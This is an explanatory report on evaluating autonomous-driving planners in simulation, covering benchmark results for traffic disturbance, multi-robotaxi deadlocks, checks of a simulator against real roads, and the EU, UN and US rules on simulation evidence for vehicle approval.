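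| Policy | Trips completed | Collision score | Disturbance score | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM-based controller | 89% | 0.87 | 0.52 | 71.8 |
| CARLA Traffic Manager | 81% | 0.92 | 0.49 | 64.6 |
| LEAD | 56% | 0.84 | 0.15 | 54.2 |
| UniAD | 33% | 0.77 | 0.24 | 49.2 |
| Alpamayo | 34% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 37.5 |

LEAD, an end-to-end policy, does well on Bench2Drive, which scores only the ego. Here its collision score is close to that of the IDM-based controller, but far fewer trips finished within the observation period. Its disturbance score of 0.15 means that a follower loses roughly five or six times as much speed as the leader. Counting only collisions would have shown little difference between LEAD and the IDM-based controller.

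The comparison favours the two rule-based policies, which receive exact positions from the simulator while the other three work from sensor data. The disturbance scores come from only 24 runs per policy. The IDM-based controller's collision score equals about one collision every 7 km, so this traffic is much more dangerous than a real street. The results are good evidence that ego scores can miss harm to traffic flow, but they don't show how much harm LEAD would do in a real city.

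When one policy drives every car, the simulation resembles a street full of robotaxis from one company. Planners that share a weakness can block one another. For example, two cautious cars that meet in a narrow street may both wait, and neither is more likely to go first because they run the same software. Dong and colleagues average this setting with the mixed one in their published scores, so readers cannot tell from the table which was worse.

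Real fleets have had this kind of trouble. In June 2022, more than half a dozen Cruise robotaxis clustered at a San Francisco junction and blocked it for around two hours, until staff moved them. In 2024, Waymo cars manoeuvring in a San Francisco car park at night repeatedly honked at one another because their software sounded the horn when another car reversed too close. Testing one ego among simulated human drivers would not reveal either problem. A developer can look for them by putting two, five and ten copies of the planner into the same scene and counting deadlocks and blocked lanes as well as collisions.

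### Checking the simulator against the road

A claim about real driving needs evidence that the simulator gets the relevant things right. Different checks cover different parts of the simulator, and the behaviour of other drivers is the hardest part to check.

Dong and colleagues checked the images and road layout in their maps by giving a driving model called OneVL real camera images and then rendered images of the same moments, with the other cars in their recorded positions. Over five seconds, the positions the model planned from the two sets of images differed by 0.80 m on average, and the final positions by 2.14 m. That is close enough for many purposes, though perhaps not for driving through a narrow gap between parked cars. Because the traffic was recorded, the check doesn't test the traffic policy.

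To check the traffic policy, the tester needs recordings of real encounters with the automated car. For each recorded merge, the tester starts the simulation a few seconds beforehand, with the software version that was driving at the time, and runs it many times. Over several hundred merges, the simulated following cars should brake about as hard and as often as the real ones did. If 5% of real following cars braked harder than 3 m/s² and 30% of simulated ones did, the simulator's collision rate for merges is not a reliable estimate of the real one. The tester should keep these encounters out of the traffic policy's training data.

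Track tests are better suited to checking brakes, sensors and reaction times. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out how fully automated vehicles win approval in the EU, includes a standard for cut-ins. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is above

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

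Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed difference, $\beta$ is the vehicle's maximum braking (6 m/s² if everyone aboard wears a seat belt), $\rho$ is a reaction time of 0.1 s and $\tau$ is the 0.3 s it takes to reach full braking. For a car that cuts in 10 m/s slower than the vehicle, the limit is 1.08 s. If the car enters the lane 12 m ahead, the vehicle has 1.2 s and must avoid a collision. At 10 m it has 1.0 s, and the rule no longer requires it to avoid one. The standard applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. A tester could use the same formula to separate avoidable from unavoidable cut-ins in simulation. But on a track the other car follows a script, so the test can't show how a person would have responded.

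Deployment data include real people, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose simulation predicts five at-fault collisions per million kilometres and the fleet has two in its first million. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.2 to 7.2, which is consistent with the prediction but would also be consistent with a prediction of one. The comparison also requires the distance driven. In its comments to US regulators, Consumer Reports (2026) argues that crash counts without miles travelled cannot support an informed judgement of safety.

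A traffic model that reproduces existing recordings perfectly may still mispredict future traffic, because people may drive differently near automated cars. A driver who learns that robotaxis always give way may start cutting in front of them. Recordings made before robotaxis arrived don't include this behaviour, and it may change again as people get used to them.

An automated car can also change the traffic behind it even when nobody recognises it as automated. Dong and colleagues cite one field experiment in which a single controlled car damped stop-and-go waves among human drivers, and another in which commercial adaptive cruise control made disturbances grow. A company could test whether people treat recognisable robotaxis differently by comparing how drivers behave around marked and unmarked cars running the same software on the same streets.

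### What regulators require

Under the EU rules, approval may draw on simulation, track tests and road tests, but the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. A manufacturer that uses simulation must show how well the simulated results match physical tests, keep a record of each software release and estimate how uncertain the results are. If random variation affects the simulation, the manufacturer must measure the variance and be able to repeat any run exactly. If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer must add a safety margin.

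The rules require some variety in how other road users behave. In the physical cut-in tests, for instance, the other vehicle follows scripted movements and must enter at different distances and speeds, sometimes accelerating and sometimes braking. The rules don't explicitly require more than one traffic policy in simulation. The closest requirement is to quantify the uncertainty from modelling assumptions, and the text gives the example of comparing different modelling approaches "whenever possible". Running a planner with both IDM and SMART traffic would fit that description well, but a manufacturer could probably satisfy the requirement in other ways.

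For turns across traffic, the rules instead assume a single kind of driver, who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². At 15 m/s, this driver needs 60 m to stop, so the automated vehicle must leave a gap of at least four seconds. This assumption leaves a sensible margin for an attentive driver, but a distracted driver who takes three seconds to react would need 82.5 m.

The EU text also uses "closed loop" more narrowly than most driving research does. It classifies a test with recorded traffic as open loop, because the other road users don't respond to the system. A manufacturer that reports nuPlan log-replay results as closed-loop evidence would be using the researchers' definition, not the legal one.

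A footnote suggests a target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. Supporting that target with the zero-failure bound would take about 30 million hours without a death. Simulating those hours in 9.1-second episodes at BehaviorBench's speed would take nearly 700 years on one processor core, or less than a month on 10,000 cores, which a large company could afford. The result would still apply only to the traffic policies and scenarios in the test, and BehaviorBench doesn't model injuries.

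*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left the part on simulation unchanged. It mainly added requirements for automated valet parking, including that the system must be designed to avoid any negative effect on traffic flow.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The rules are set out in two texts. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, so in early December 2026 it was still legally a draft. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States that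 let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Both texts depend less on fixed tests than the EU rules do. Japan's representative explains, in session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The summary of the technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing as parts of validation.

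The new UN rules require virtual tools to meet credibility criteria, but the official summaries do not mention a requirement to vary the traffic policy. Such a detail could also appear in the guidance on interpreting the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, that guidance was still in draft in September, with a vote expected in March 2027. Either way, an assessor reading a safety case like Heron's could ask why the developer chose its traffic policies.

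In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA, the US federal agency for vehicle safety, asked for views on the draft technical regulation in January 2026. The notice imposes no requirements on simulation evidence. Countries that have signed the underlying agreement are expected to start adopting a technical regulation into national law, but they can decline if they explain why.

Consumer Reports points out that the US relies mainly on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, with NHTSA stepping in through enforcement and defect investigations once the vehicles are on the road. It wants independent experts or the agency to assess safety cases, so that the cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also asks NHTSA to clarify how to measure the draft's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver". To define that measurement for simulation, NHTSA would also have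 to specify the surrounding traffic.
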